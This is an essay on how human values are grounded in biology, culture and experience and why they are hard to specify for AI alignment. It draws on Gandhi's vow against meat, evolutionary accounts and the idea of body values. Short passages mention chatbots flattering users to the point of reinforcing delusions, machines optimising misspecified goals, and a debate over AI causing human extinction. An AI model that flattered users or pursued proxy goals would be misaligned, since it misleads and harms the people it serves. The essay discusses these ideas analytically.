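# How human values are grounded in biology, culture and experience, and why they are hard to specify formally

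## What a value is and what a formal specification would have to do

Human values are the standards by which people judge that some things are better than others, for example that honesty is better than deceit or safety is better than danger. They are rooted in the body and its evolutionary history, in the culture a person grows up in, and in that person's experiences. Psychologists, anthropologists, economists and philosophers have studied them, mostly in ordinary language. A designer who wants an artificial intelligence to act on human values has to specify them more exactly, in a form the machine can use, and many researchers doubt that anybody could do this with a formula or a list of rules. Whether they are right depends on what values are, where they come from, and what the formula or rules would have to achieve.

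Much of the technical literature skips these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in their place. The sample was built from four much-cited papers, three of them about training systems on human feedback, so a heavy reliance on preferences is to be expected. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Even with a generous allowance for that disagreement, many researchers use the word without defining it.

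### A meal

A single value judgement can involve many considerations. Suppose a hungry person is served meat at a friend's table. The person's family and religion forbid eating it. The smell may be tempting or revolting, the friend will take a refusal badly, and the person once promised a parent never to eat meat.

Mohandas Gandhi went through most of this in his youth. As a boy he ate meat in secret with a friend who regarded it as a kind of reform. In *A Tragedy (Continued)*, a chapter of his autobiography, he recalls that the first goat's meat made him sick, and that a live goat seemed to bleat inside him whenever he dropped off to sleep. The friend then arranged finer dishes in a dining hall, and over about a year and half a dozen feasts Gandhi came to relish them. He still stopped, because after each feast he had to lie to his mother about why he had no appetite for dinner. When he later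 wanted to go to England, she feared that he would start eating meat there. *M K Gandhi an Autobiography* relates that a Jain monk who advised the family proposed an oath. Gandhi vowed "not to touch wine, woman and meat", and his mother let him go.

### The terms

A value is a lasting criterion by which a person or organism treats some options as better than others. One of Gandhi's values was truthfulness towards his parents, which applied to dinner and would have applied equally to money or schoolwork. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) lists the features of values that psychologists widely agree on: a value is a belief about desirable ends or ways of acting, it holds across situations, it guides choice and judgement, and it has a rank among the person's other values. By this definition, security and independence are values, but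 thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses a much broader definition that counts any systematic preference as a value, so even a cell membrane that admits nutrients and keeps out toxins has a primitive value system. By this definition the body already has values, whereas for Schwartz it has needs, which people turn into values when they put them into words as goals.

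People seldom notice their values in everyday decisions. According to *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), they become aware of their values when an action they are considering serves one value they cherish and harms another, as the secret feasts did.

A drive is an inborn mechanism that pushes an organism towards certain conditions or away from others. Hunger is the clearest example, since nobody has to learn it. It serves homeostasis, the regulation of a bodily quantity around a set point. A body sweats when it overheats, shivers when it cools down, and gets hungry when it is short of energy, until a full stomach stops the hunger. Regulating a quantity differs from pursuing as much of it as possible. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whom Heylighen cites, also thought of goals in general as many connected variables that a system has to keep within limits.

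A preference is a ranking of particular options, stated in words or shown in choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the word can refer to a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. These can conflict, as they did when Gandhi ate meat. At first he judged that eating it was a duty but could not get it down. Later he relished the dishes but judged that he must stop. A ranking of meat and vegetables would also leave out his reasons for ranking them as he did, and the value lies in those reasons.

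*Culture and Social Behavior*, a book chapter, defines norms as rules or expectations about how the members of a group should behave. "No meat" was a norm of Gandhi's household. Someone can obey a norm without sharing the value behind it, as Gandhi did for a time when he abstained from meat while still believing that eating it was right. Groups can hold values too, according to *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychology of values. If a household values compassion for animals, its ban on meat is a norm that applies that value to what its members eat.

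The remaining terms come from mathematics and computing. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a vegetable dinner with the friend gets 10, a vegetable dinner alone 6, and a meat dinner with the friend 2. These numbers rank the outcomes (company is good, but avoiding meat matters more) and also determine which risks are worth taking. If an invitation carries an even chance of either dinner with the friend, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, the same as a vegetable dinner alone. Smart and colleagues found that 87% of the papers they read rely, openly or implicitly, on maximising such a function.

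A reward function gives a learning system a number for each state or action, and from these numbers the system learns what to do. A meal-planning program might gain one point for every nourishing dish and lose five for every dish with meat. In the usual set-up, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, the utility of a whole course of events is simply the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

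Here ξ is a sequence of states *s* and actions *a*, and *R* is the reward at step *t*. A reward defined this way can miss a broken promise. Eating meat tonight is a breach only because of an oath sworn before the voyage, so tonight's reward cannot reflect the breach unless the description of tonight's state includes the oath. The designer therefore has to anticipate promises and build them into the state. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but because it is more general, it is harder to infer from what people do and often harder to compute.

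Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program or text that fully specifies something. "The letter A repeated a thousand times" is a short description of a long string. A thousand random letters almost never have a description much shorter than a direct encoding of the letters, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes but fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can shrink by even ten bytes. (Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website about AI alignment, makes the same point with the far more cautious figure of one in 1,024.) This count applies to strings in general and doesn't show whether a particular string, or a particular person's values, is one of the rare compressible ones.

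### Rules and readers

Gandhi's oath was a specification in words, but the words did not settle whether he could eat eggs. In England, a dietary reformer praised eggs and held that they were not meat. Gandhi accepted this and ate eggs for less than a fortnight. In *Experiments in Dietetics*, another chapter of the autobiography, he gives three definitions of meat that he came across in England. The first covered only the flesh of birds and beasts, which allowed fish and eggs. The second covered the flesh of all living creatures, which ruled out fish but still allowed eggs. The third added everything that living creatures produce, including eggs and milk. He decided that he was bound by his mother's understanding of meat, not by whichever definition had the most merit, and he knew that hers included eggs. He mentions giving up eggs but not milk, so her understanding may not have matched any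 of the three.

Each of those English definitions could be part of a formal specification. A formal specification is a function, program or set of rules that settles every case, including cases its author did not foresee, with no further appeal to anyone's judgement. The oath as his mother understood it, by contrast, was a description, and it worked because a reader, in this case her son, used his knowledge of her to supply what the words left out. Settling every case is easy, since a rule that permits everything does that. The hard part is getting verdicts on new cases that agree with what the person cares about when nobody is there to ask.

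*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction within AI between utility functions or preference orderings and "values-as-text", such as the constitutions and policy documents that AI companies write for language models to interpret. The paper criticizes both. A preference ordering doesn't record reasons, so a person who puts career before relationships out of ambition looks the same as one who does so under social pressure. Free text can state reasons, but it lacks a fixed structure that would make reasoning from them reliable.

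A constitution comes close to being a formal specification when it is combined with a fixed language model and a fixed way of choosing the model's output, because the combination returns an answer to any case that fits into a prompt. But the text is only a small part of that specification. The answers depend mostly on the billions of numbers inside the model, which come from training rather than from a human author.

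### Four ways to resist specification

The claim that human values are hard to specify can mean four different things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Saying that values are hard to specify formally can mean that no function could score every option in a way that matches a person's values. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, but a person may find neither of two options better and not find them equal either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A gap differs from a tie because adding a small bonus to either option would settle a tie but may not settle a gap. If people's values do contain such gaps, neither a longer formula nor better data would help, because there is no complete ranking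 to find.

Another view is that the function exists but is too long to write, which Arbital calls the complexity of value thesis. In Arbital's example, a designer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. The designer must then explain what makes a human relationship good. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. Arbital concedes that a fairly small program might in principle pick out human values by rerunning evolutionary histories until one produced something like humanity. But it would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. The thesis is therefore about specifications that somebody could acceptably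 use.

The claim about inference is that behaviour does not contain enough information for a machine to work out people's values by watching them. If it did, nobody would have to write values out by hand. Gandhi never ate meat again after the last of the feasts, and an observer would have taken him for a convinced vegetarian, but at the time he meant to eat meat openly once his parents were dead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples better, but a utility function that assigns the value one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits the record equally well. Several theorems state the difficulty in general form. Values could have a short and complete description and still be impossible to infer from behaviour.

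Finally, even somebody who had written down the function might be unable to optimise it safely, or at all. Many utility functions are intractable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one that favours road networks on which a travelling salesperson can visit every town below a certain cost. Checking whether a large network qualifies can take a great deal of computation. Small errors can also make optimisation unsafe. One example on Arbital is a definition of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes, of which a machine has 950. The machine could achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance if the missing part required that somebody be conscious to experience the good life. King Midas made a mistake of this kind when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he had to eat.

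Authors do not always separate these claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for gaps, hidden preferences and intractability in a single paragraph. Heylighen calls it fundamentally impossible to specify a complete utility function because no physical computer could map and evaluate all the possible outcomes. Although this sounds like a denial that such a function exists, his reason concerns only whether it can be written down and optimised.

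There are five main positions on where values come from, and a person could hold several of them at once. Heylighen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky trace values to mechanisms that natural selection built. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller attributes values to the whole body, not just the brain. Other writers think the genes supply little more than a few crude drives, and each person learns the rest from what those drives reward. Those who put culture first trace values to the language, rules and practices that people adopt from others. Schwartz finds a simple structure beneath the variety of values, a circle of ten types with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

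## Values as evolved substitutes for natural selection

Heylighen and Yudkowsky both trace human values to natural selection, and both conclude that people have a great many values and could not write most of them down. Heylighen starts from the chemistry of living cells, and Yudkowsky from the question of why people use contraceptives if they evolved to reproduce. In both accounts, natural selection weeds out bad actions only through their effects on survival and reproduction, which is too late to help the organism that took them. An organism does better if something inside it can reject a bad action beforehand. On this view, human values are such internal tests, and people have so many because natural selection kept adding new tests to old ones.

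### How staying alive divides the world into good and bad

A thirsty animal looks for water and a plant short of water grows deeper roots, but a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen explains this difference by autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces its own components, from proteins and membranes to whole organs. An organism has to take in energy and materials and get rid of waste to keep this process going, and it dies if the process stops. A flame also needs a constant supply of fuel, but it does nothing to find more. Organisms seek out what they need because natural selection eliminated those that didn't.

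Once a process can fail, some things around it help keep it going and others threaten it. Food, shelter and mates are good for an animal, while poison, cold and predators are bad for it. Heylighen takes this division to be the origin of value, and it doesn't depend on anybody's feelings. Elżanowski (2024), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls such values biological and dates them to the first self-copying molecules, about 3.5 billion years ago. In his view, most organisms have only biological values. They don't experience good or bad, and only an outside observer can recognise what is good for them.

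Elżanowski, however, disagrees with accounts that treat bodily balance, or homeostasis, as the goal. He regards it as only an interim goal, because organisms let it be disturbed when this improves their chances of reproducing. Pacific salmon, for example, stop feeding on their way upriver, spawn, and die. Heylighen's account can still explain the salmon because it counts reproduction as part of autopoiesis, but this stretches the term, which refers to an organism's upkeep of its own body. Elżanowski's view also adds a source of conflict among evolved values, since what keeps an animal alive can differ from what spreads its genes.

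### Layers of selectors

An animal that eats a poisonous berry may die, and over many generations such deaths leave a population that avoids the berry. A bitter taste gets the same result faster, because the animal spits the berry out and survives. Heylighen calls taste a vicarious selector because it acts in place of natural selection. He takes the term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Vicarious selectors sometimes fail, since some poisonous fruits taste sweet. But organisms whose selectors fail systematically leave fewer descendants, and over time natural selection has added selectors that make up for the failures of the early ones.

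The cell membrane is the most primitive selector on Heylighen's list. Bacteria also steer by chemical concentrations, which is called chemotaxis. When a bacterium senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, it keeps changing direction until it is heading towards the food and away from the poison. In larger animals, hormones track energy reserves, water and stress, immune mechanisms distinguish harmful substances from harmless ones, and pain signals an injury. Pain makes an animal pull back after a thorn bush pricks it, but learned associations let it recognise the bush and walk round it before it is hurt. People add concepts, reasoning and social norms, which help them prepare for dangers they cannot yet perceive.

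Newer selectors act alongside older ones rather than replacing them. A person who knows an injection will do them good still feels the needle. A guest who is served forbidden meat is influenced at once by hunger, the fear of giving offence and the memory of a promise, although some of these selectors are far older than others.

According to Heylighen, organisms do not combine their selectors' evaluations into a single number. Each selector responds to its own part of the situation, and which one prevails depends on the circumstances. People who want to lose weight can eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their goal when they are less hungry. An animal approaching food may turn and flee when a twig cracks. He considers this inconsistency useful because it prevents any one criterion from pushing behaviour to an extreme. He compares conscious decision-making to a discussion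 in the brain's "global workspace", a proposed system that makes selected information available to many mental processes at once.

People notice little of this. They can tell sweet from bitter, but they cannot fully explain why something strikes them as beautiful or unfair. Heylighen thinks very old biological instincts lie behind such intuitions. If so, a designer who asks people to list their values will get an incomplete list. Methods other than introspection may get around this limit. For example, physiologists have used experiments to work out much of how the brain regulates thirst, a process nobody can observe by introspection.

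### Campbell's shortcuts and Pugh's machines

Campbell developed the idea of vicarious selection to explain how organisms gain knowledge. He also named the field of evolutionary epistemology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on it. His last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), restates his 1960 position that all real gains in knowledge begin with blind trials, meaning that nothing indicates beforehand which of them will succeed. The environment eliminates most of them, and the organism or the species keeps the rest. Eyesight is a shortcut because it spares an animal from trying every path on foot. But eyes themselves came from earlier blind trials, so they embody information about the environments in which they evolved.

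Campbell was mainly concerned with perception and science. In a 1995 issue of Evolution and Cognition, he narrowed his use of "knowledge" to shortcuts such as vision, trial-and-error learning and dialogue, and stopped applying it to bodily form, however well adapted. But the idea extends easily from knowledge to values. The preface to that issue quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution. They argue that natural selection has arranged the sensations of reward and punishment so that learning normally favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce.

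Heylighen took the same step. His 1990s summary of Campbell, *Evolutionary Epistemology* on the Principia Cybernetica Web, treats selectors as stored knowledge. By 2026 he was arguing that valuing and predicting are inseparable, since an eater who finds a taste unpleasant both dislikes the food and implicitly predicts that it will cause illness.

An example in *Vicarious Selectors*, another page on Principia Cybernetica Web, shows why his account of value also needs autopoiesis. A crystal template retains molecules in arrangements that are stable anyway, so it speeds up a selection that would have happened without it. The crystal meets the definition of a vicarious selector, but nothing is good or bad for it.

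A similar account of values came from engineering. George Edgin Pugh, who headed the company Decision-Science Applications, noticed that the automated decision systems he and his colleagues designed were coming to resemble the brain. In *Values and the Theory of Motivation*, published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, Pugh (1979) compares two designs. A stimulus-response machine classifies its situation and looks up the matching response in a table. As the machine's surroundings become more varied, the table has to cover more situations and combinations of them. A value-driven machine instead uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of several possible actions, scores each outcome with a value function, and carries out the action with the highest score.

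The designer has to supply the value function, which Pugh found one of the hardest parts of the work. It often had to be very complex, and small changes to it could greatly alter the machine's behaviour. He argued that the brain's values came from natural selection, which produced sensations such as pain, hunger, pride and shame. (He counts all of these as values, although he acknowledges that psychologists call them drives, emotions or sensations.) People consciously experience these sensations, much as they experience colour, but have no access to the process that generates them. From these primary values people develop secondary ones, such as habits and ethical principles, which save them from having to predict every consequence. Chess players similarly assign points to the pieces, although only checkmate wins the game.

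Psychologists had usually tried to explain behaviour with as few motives as possible. Pugh predicted a large number of motives, many of which would depend on experience in complicated ways, and he thought nobody could work out the details from theory alone. He and Heylighen therefore agree that there are many values and that their workings are hidden. Unlike Heylighen, Pugh thought every sensation adds to or subtracts from a single internal scale of pleasure and displeasure, which he called a utility scale.

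Both men also include culture among the selectors. Campbell applied blind variation and selective retention to social evolution in an address to the American Psychological Association, which *Zygon* reprinted in 1976, though he warned that this was speculation. Pugh also reports Campbell's observation that one can roughly predict what a society will moralise about from the conflicts between its members' inherited motives and its own interests. Cultural selectors, the newest, may therefore work against much older ones, as a norm against greed works against appetite.

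### Why people do not simply want descendants

Evolutionary biologists measure success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (Read the Sequences, 2007), Yudkowsky asks why natural selection, which favours genes by this criterion alone, did not produce creatures that care about nothing else. Such a creature, he writes, would have sex only to reproduce and would stop eating sweets once they did its descendants more harm than good. After the menopause, a female would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden and would then kill herself.

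Yudkowsky thinks this is possible. The creature would eat even without feeling hunger, because it would know that a starved parent has no more children. It also would not need an instinct of curiosity if it knew that ancestors who investigated certain kinds of problem had left more descendants.

However, natural selection could not practically have produced such a mind. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No early animal could work out that eating sugar in autumn would build the fat it needed to survive the winter and have young the next summer. But an animal could learn where to find apples if they tasted good. The sweetness rewarded it within seconds, and in the long run animals that sought sweetness left more descendants. Natural selection therefore produced many such rewards, including those for eating, sex, building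 nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out.

When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. To pursue fitness directly, they would have needed a different motivational system and a concept that nobody had. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and inclusive fitness is a more recent and subtler idea. A programmer who had just invented planning could have replaced the old rewards with the goal they served, but natural selection cannot redesign a whole system at once. Humans were left with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire" instead of the single goal of fitness.

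These desires persist when circumstances change. People enjoy sex with contraception and eat chocolate when they have more than enough calories. Elżanowski similarly argues from zoology that pleasures evolved because they led animals to do things that helped them reproduce, but that to the individual a pleasure is an end in itself. Some mammals and birds go on playing as adults even though it has no strict reproductive benefit.

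This is compatible with Heylighen's claim that natural selection weeds out organisms that systematically make mistakes, because the weeding out takes time. According to Pugh, inherited motives change over millions of years, cultural traditions over hundreds or thousands, and a person's habits within a lifetime. Modern contraceptives and cheap sugar are far too recent for inherited motives to have adapted to them. Yudkowsky allows that a billion more years of natural selection might produce creatures that care only about fitness, and he is glad that this has not happened.

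If people wanted only to pass on their genes, one short sentence could state their goal, and working out how to achieve it would take only facts and calculation. But people pursue the evolved substitutes as ends in themselves, so that sentence describes their values badly. For example, a machine that followed it would take away contraceptives that people want. An accurate specification has to include the substitutes and the conditions under which each applies. Nobody can derive that list from the goal of fitness, because a different set of rewards might have served reproduction just as well.

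### Values that could have turned out differently

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed that last point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that even kindness depended on accidents of primate history. Their example is that people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Early humans needed to predict whether others would help or betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had a similar brain to use as a model, and could guess what others would think and do by imagining themselves in their place. The imagined pain was not completely separate from their own feelings, so they winced. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a general goodwill.

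Natural selection could have solved the same problems in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. They might have an exact instinct for kinship that distinguished a relative who shares 50% of their genes from one who shares 12.5%. They might ally only with kin or by explicit agreement, and never feel goodwill towards strangers. Similarly, a robot arm runs on electricity and needs no blood, though somebody who knew only biological arms might suppose that every arm needs it.

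Yudkowsky and Soares add that cultural accidents shaped human values. They think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, contributed to the end of slavery, and they doubt that people were bound to reach that view some other way.

All this is conjecture, as they partly admit. They call their explanation of empathy a guess and say the truth is probably more complicated. They also have only one species as evidence, so they cannot observe how often evolution leads intelligent creatures to kindness.

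Some evidence from other traits, however, suggests that evolution may produce similar values in different species. Campbell's last paper discusses the shark and the killer whale, which have similar shapes although the killer whale is more closely related to bears. Both need speed to catch prey, and the same physical laws govern how they move through water. Social life may impose common requirements too. Pugh argues that human cooperation rests on three tendencies that sustain one another. People get angry at antisocial behaviour and punish it, they admire generosity, and they want others to admire them. People risked exclusion from the group if they cared too little about the opinion of others, but sacrificed their own interests if they cared too much. If similar pressures act on most social species, some concern for others might be common among them.

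Even so, this would explain cooperation within a group better than kindness to strangers or animals. Pugh gives the example of a little girl who wants to protect a puppy. She knows it isn't a baby, but its cute features arouse maternal feelings. In his view, natural selection preserves those feelings because of their overall effect, which includes better care for human babies. Her kindness to the puppy is a by-product, and a species with a more exact way of recognising its young might lack such kindness.

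Human values could also be contingent without being complex. Which side of the road people drive on is an accident of history, but the rule takes only a few words to state. Contingency does mean that human values can't be derived from general facts about intelligence or evolution, so finding out what people value requires studying people.

### From a complicated history to a complicated product

Thousands of years of collisions may have shaped a pebble, yet "a smooth grey ball the size of a plum" describes it fairly well. Natural selection could in principle have produced values that are just as easy to describe. The evolutionary argument therefore gives a reason to expect human values to be complex, but confirming this requires examining the values themselves.

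Contraception shows that people want something other than descendants, but not how many things they want. A species that desired only sex and sugar would still invent condoms and sweets. Yudkowsky's "thousand" is a figure of speech rather than a count. The better evidence for a large number is the variety of problems an animal has to solve, such as finding water, warmth and food and avoiding injury and infection. Different mechanisms handle these problems because a solution to one, such as drinking, does not solve the others.

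That argument works best for drives. Heylighen defines values so broadly that each new receptor or hormone that steers behaviour adds to the list of values. A long list of bodily mechanisms doesn't imply a long list of values under Schwartz's narrower definition. A person might have dozens of ways to detect danger and a single value, security, that sums them up. Testing this would require checking whether the word "security" predicts what the person will do when those mechanisms disagree.

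Elżanowski accepts the same evolutionary history but arrives at a more unified account of value. Natural selection made animals feel pain when injured, fear when facing predators and hunger when short of food, so that many biological goods and harms became good and bad experiences. Elżanowski argues that all genuine values are either generalisations from good experience, such as happiness and well-being, or means to it, such as justice and freedom. This comes close to a one-line theory of value, but it relies on a step he cannot explain, because nobody knows how neutral physical events in the brain give rise to an experience that feels good or bad.

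A common currency would not make the specification short either. Even if every experience has a place on one scale of pleasure, a designer would still have to specify how much pleasure each experience gives, to whom and in what circumstances. Pugh's value function uses a single scale, but its many complicated inputs make it hard to write. Like "do what is right", "maximise pleasure" is a short instruction, but most of its content lies in what the words refer to.

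Heylighen's claim that organisms never sum their selectors also goes beyond what evolutionary theory can establish. An animal cannot approach and flee at the same moment, so something has to settle the conflict between hunger and fear. That could be a common scale, as Pugh proposes, or a process in which the strongest signal suppresses the others, and natural selection could have produced either. Heylighen himself writes that people choose goals that score "high on their value system", which suggests some overall comparison. His main argument against a complete utility function is computational and does not depend on this claim.

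### Opposite conclusions about AI

The two sides start from similar premises but reach opposite conclusions about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Heylighen thinks that AI systems have no goals of their own. They don't maintain themselves, and they have no evolutionary history of competing for food and status, so they lack the drives that lead animals and people to seek dominance. Developers and users select them for usefulness, which he expects to make them submissive. He dismisses the danger of extinction unless AI agents become able to copy themselves with variations. Natural selection would then act on them, and they might compete with people for resources such as electricity.

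Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because kindness in humans was contingent, an AI would be unlikely to have it. An AI does not start with a human brain that it can use as a model of other people, and its training differs from human evolution at almost every step. They expect this training to produce some goals, but probably not human ones. They think teaching the AI human culture would not solve the problem, because culture affected people through the particular brains they already had.

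The disagreement is about whether a system can acquire lasting goals without having to keep itself alive. Autopoiesis explains how organisms came to have goals, but it does not rule out other ways of acquiring them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, may be one such way, since Heylighen's paper describes it as a form of vicarious selection. Natural selection for fitness produced a taste for sugar, which improved fitness only as long as sugar was scarce. Selection for usefulness might similarly produce a tendency that makes a system more useful in training but less useful elsewhere. Heylighen mentions one candidate, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, which can reinforce delusions. He regards this as an acquired preference without any drive behind it. But such a preference can do harm whether or not the machine has anything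 at stake, and how much harm depends on how consistently the machine acts on it and what the machine can do.

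## The claim that the whole body has values

Heylighen finds the beginnings of value in single cells, while Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, attributes values to the organs of people alive today. In a 2022 essay for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI, he argued that work on AI alignment attends to the brain's values, the ones people state or show in their choices, and neglects those of the rest of the body. The essay at first drew a single three-word comment, according to *Embodied cognition is a hot topic in cognitive science*, a forum post that asks whether AI safety researchers are overlooking the subject. Much of the useful criticism therefore comes from people who were writing about other subjects.

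### Regulation that nobody notices

Miller starts from how little people can sense of their own bodies. He points out that if brains contained a model of the organs, hormones and immune cells, nobody would have needed to dissect corpses to learn anatomy, and immunology would have begun centuries earlier. Yet the body regulates its blood sugar, muscle mass and much else through thousands of adaptations that the brain cannot describe.

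Miller then compares the body's homeostatic mechanisms to a thermostat. Control engineers say a thermostat has a goal, which an observer can discover by noting when the heating comes on. The thermostat doesn't have to feel anything. If that is enough for having a goal, then every homeostatic mechanism in the body has one too, although evolution put it there rather than a designer. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what somebody does instead of asking. Miller reads the body's set points as revealed preferences and calls them collectively body values or embodied values.

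The gut is one of Miller's examples. It has its own nervous system, with 200 to 600 million neurons, about as many as a pigeon or an octopus has. This system can run digestion without the brain or spinal cord, and it can learn, for instance by habituating to a repeated stimulus. Miller doesn't know whether it is sentient, but he thinks it has preferences that AI systems might need to respect. Pregnancy is another example. The mother's body, the placenta and the fetus interact in ways she cannot perceive, and the result can be a healthy baby or a miscarriage. The body also has many defences against cells that mutate and multiply without restraint, and most people don't know these defences are at work.

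Bodily processes can also conflict with what a person says. An anorexic girl tells her AI assistant that she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her heartbeat slows and her electrolytes drift towards a fatal imbalance. A student who has failed his classes and lost his girlfriend wants to kill himself, although every organ except his brain is working to keep him alive. Miller asks whose preferences the assistant should follow, and clearly leans towards the body in both cases. But he thinks people might well want the assistant to honour a living will if a terminally ill patient in severe pain wants to die while the body is still working to survive.

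Miller infers that asking people what they want isn't enough. Organs can't answer questions, so a designer has to learn from evolutionary biology and medicine what each organ does and what damages it. An AI system might also need medical sensors as well as a keyboard and a microphone, so that it can serve people who can't express a wish, such as babies and patients under anaesthetic. More drastically, Miller concludes that if alignment requires a detailed understanding of the body, and that understanding will take longer to acquire than human-level AI will take to build, then alignment will fail unless people delay the AI and do the biology first.

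Some of his support for this is weak. He calculates that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight, 1% of its cell types and 0.5% of its cells, and concludes that it would get hardly any votes in a democracy of organs. But a small part can still determine where the whole goes, as the driver of a full bus does.

### Different kinds of value

Two days after that essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller posted its companion, *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022), on the forum LessWrong. It concerns variety within one person's values, and its argument would hold even if organs had no values. He argues that reflexes, emotions, conscious preferences, social norms, sacred values and taboos depend on different psychological mechanisms. Standard utility theory treats a liking for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's refusal of pork as the same kind of thing, differing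 only in strength.

Miller imagines a working mother who tells a new household AI what she likes, including chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, her baby's safety, promotions, criminal justice reform and Mass on Sundays. He thinks the AI would benefit from knowing that one of these is a food preference and another a religious value, because people treat these kinds of values differently. They weigh one hotel or film against another without much thought, but many will not trade a wedding vow or a commandment for anything. Different kinds of values also allow different guesses about what else a person values. Someone who knows that a man is an Orthodox Jew can predict a lot about his diet but very little about his taste in films.

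People also acquire and revise these values in different ways. An aversion to a disgusting food may be fixed by the age of ten, while religious belief often wavers in adolescence and settles after marriage. Cuisines, fashions and rituals spread through a population by different routes. Honesty varies too, since hardly anybody lies about preferring an aisle seat, whereas political and religious professions are often partly for show. (Miller adds that genes account for more of the differences between people in some kinds than in others.)

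Miller himself raises the main objection, that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm trained on every book, video, purchase and vote might find all these patterns without help from psychologists. He concedes that this could work in principle but asks how anyone would check the result. A system that handles food and films well may still mishandle sex or religion, and testers without a list of the kinds of values may never test it on those. When a reader objected, Miller replied that he had not pictured programmers designing a representation of each kind by hand, and that he did not know how to solve the problem. His argument therefore supports broader testing, but it leaves open whether one function could represent all the kinds, since a function can score a broken vow very differently from a missed film.

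### Does a liver have values?

The case for body values depends on the step from the thermostat to the organ, and Miller himself was unsure about that step. Of the 1,553 Twitter followers who answered his poll, 35% said bodies literally have unconscious values and preferences, 40% said they do not, and 9% said they do only metaphorically. He warned against taking the poll seriously as data.

One difficulty is that even the thermostat's goal may depend on who is looking. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that goals exist only once an observer has picked out the variables that define them. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and an observer who recorded only the sound could describe the heart as a device for keeping a steady beat. Miller answers this kind of doubt by distinguishing teleology, which he describes as projecting purposes onto inanimate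 matter, from teleonomy, which means recognising adaptations that evolved because they helped organisms survive and reproduce. On this view, pumping is the heart's purpose because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, and the noise is a by-product.

That gives organs functions that don't depend on an observer. Whether it also gives them values is a separate question, and the environmental ethicist John Basl has followed the reasoning further than Miller did. In his review of Basl's *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Dunnington explains that Basl accepts selection as a source of real purposes, and even of welfare. Weeds exist because their ancestors survived and reproduced, so weed killer is literally bad for them. But people also selected corkscrews for opening bottles, so by the same argument a corkscrew has a purpose and a welfare. Basl accepts this too, and concludes that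 we don't have to take a thing into account for its own sake just because it has a welfare. If he is right, that applies to a liver too, even if it can do well or badly.

Someone who thinks organs have values might reply that corkscrews and thermostats, unlike organs, get their purposes from outside. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, similarly holds that a designer gives a machine its goal, while a living system's most basic goal comes from its own self-maintenance. But this contrast supports the case for the organism more than the case for the organ, because a liver keeps going only inside a body that supplies it with blood, and what it does there makes sense as a contribution to that body's survival. The paper also denies that pursuing a goal is enough for full agency, which requires a system to adjust how it interacts with the world in light of things that have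 not happened yet.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, rejects the search for a line between things that care and things that don't. He asks those who say that only living things really care about anything whether they include fish, single cells, or mitochondria, whose ancestors were independent organisms. Engineers can now build hybrids of living tissue and machinery that straddle any such line. He proposes to settle each case by testing which methods predict and change a system's behaviour most efficiently. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly ascribes a goal to an entity where that description is useful.

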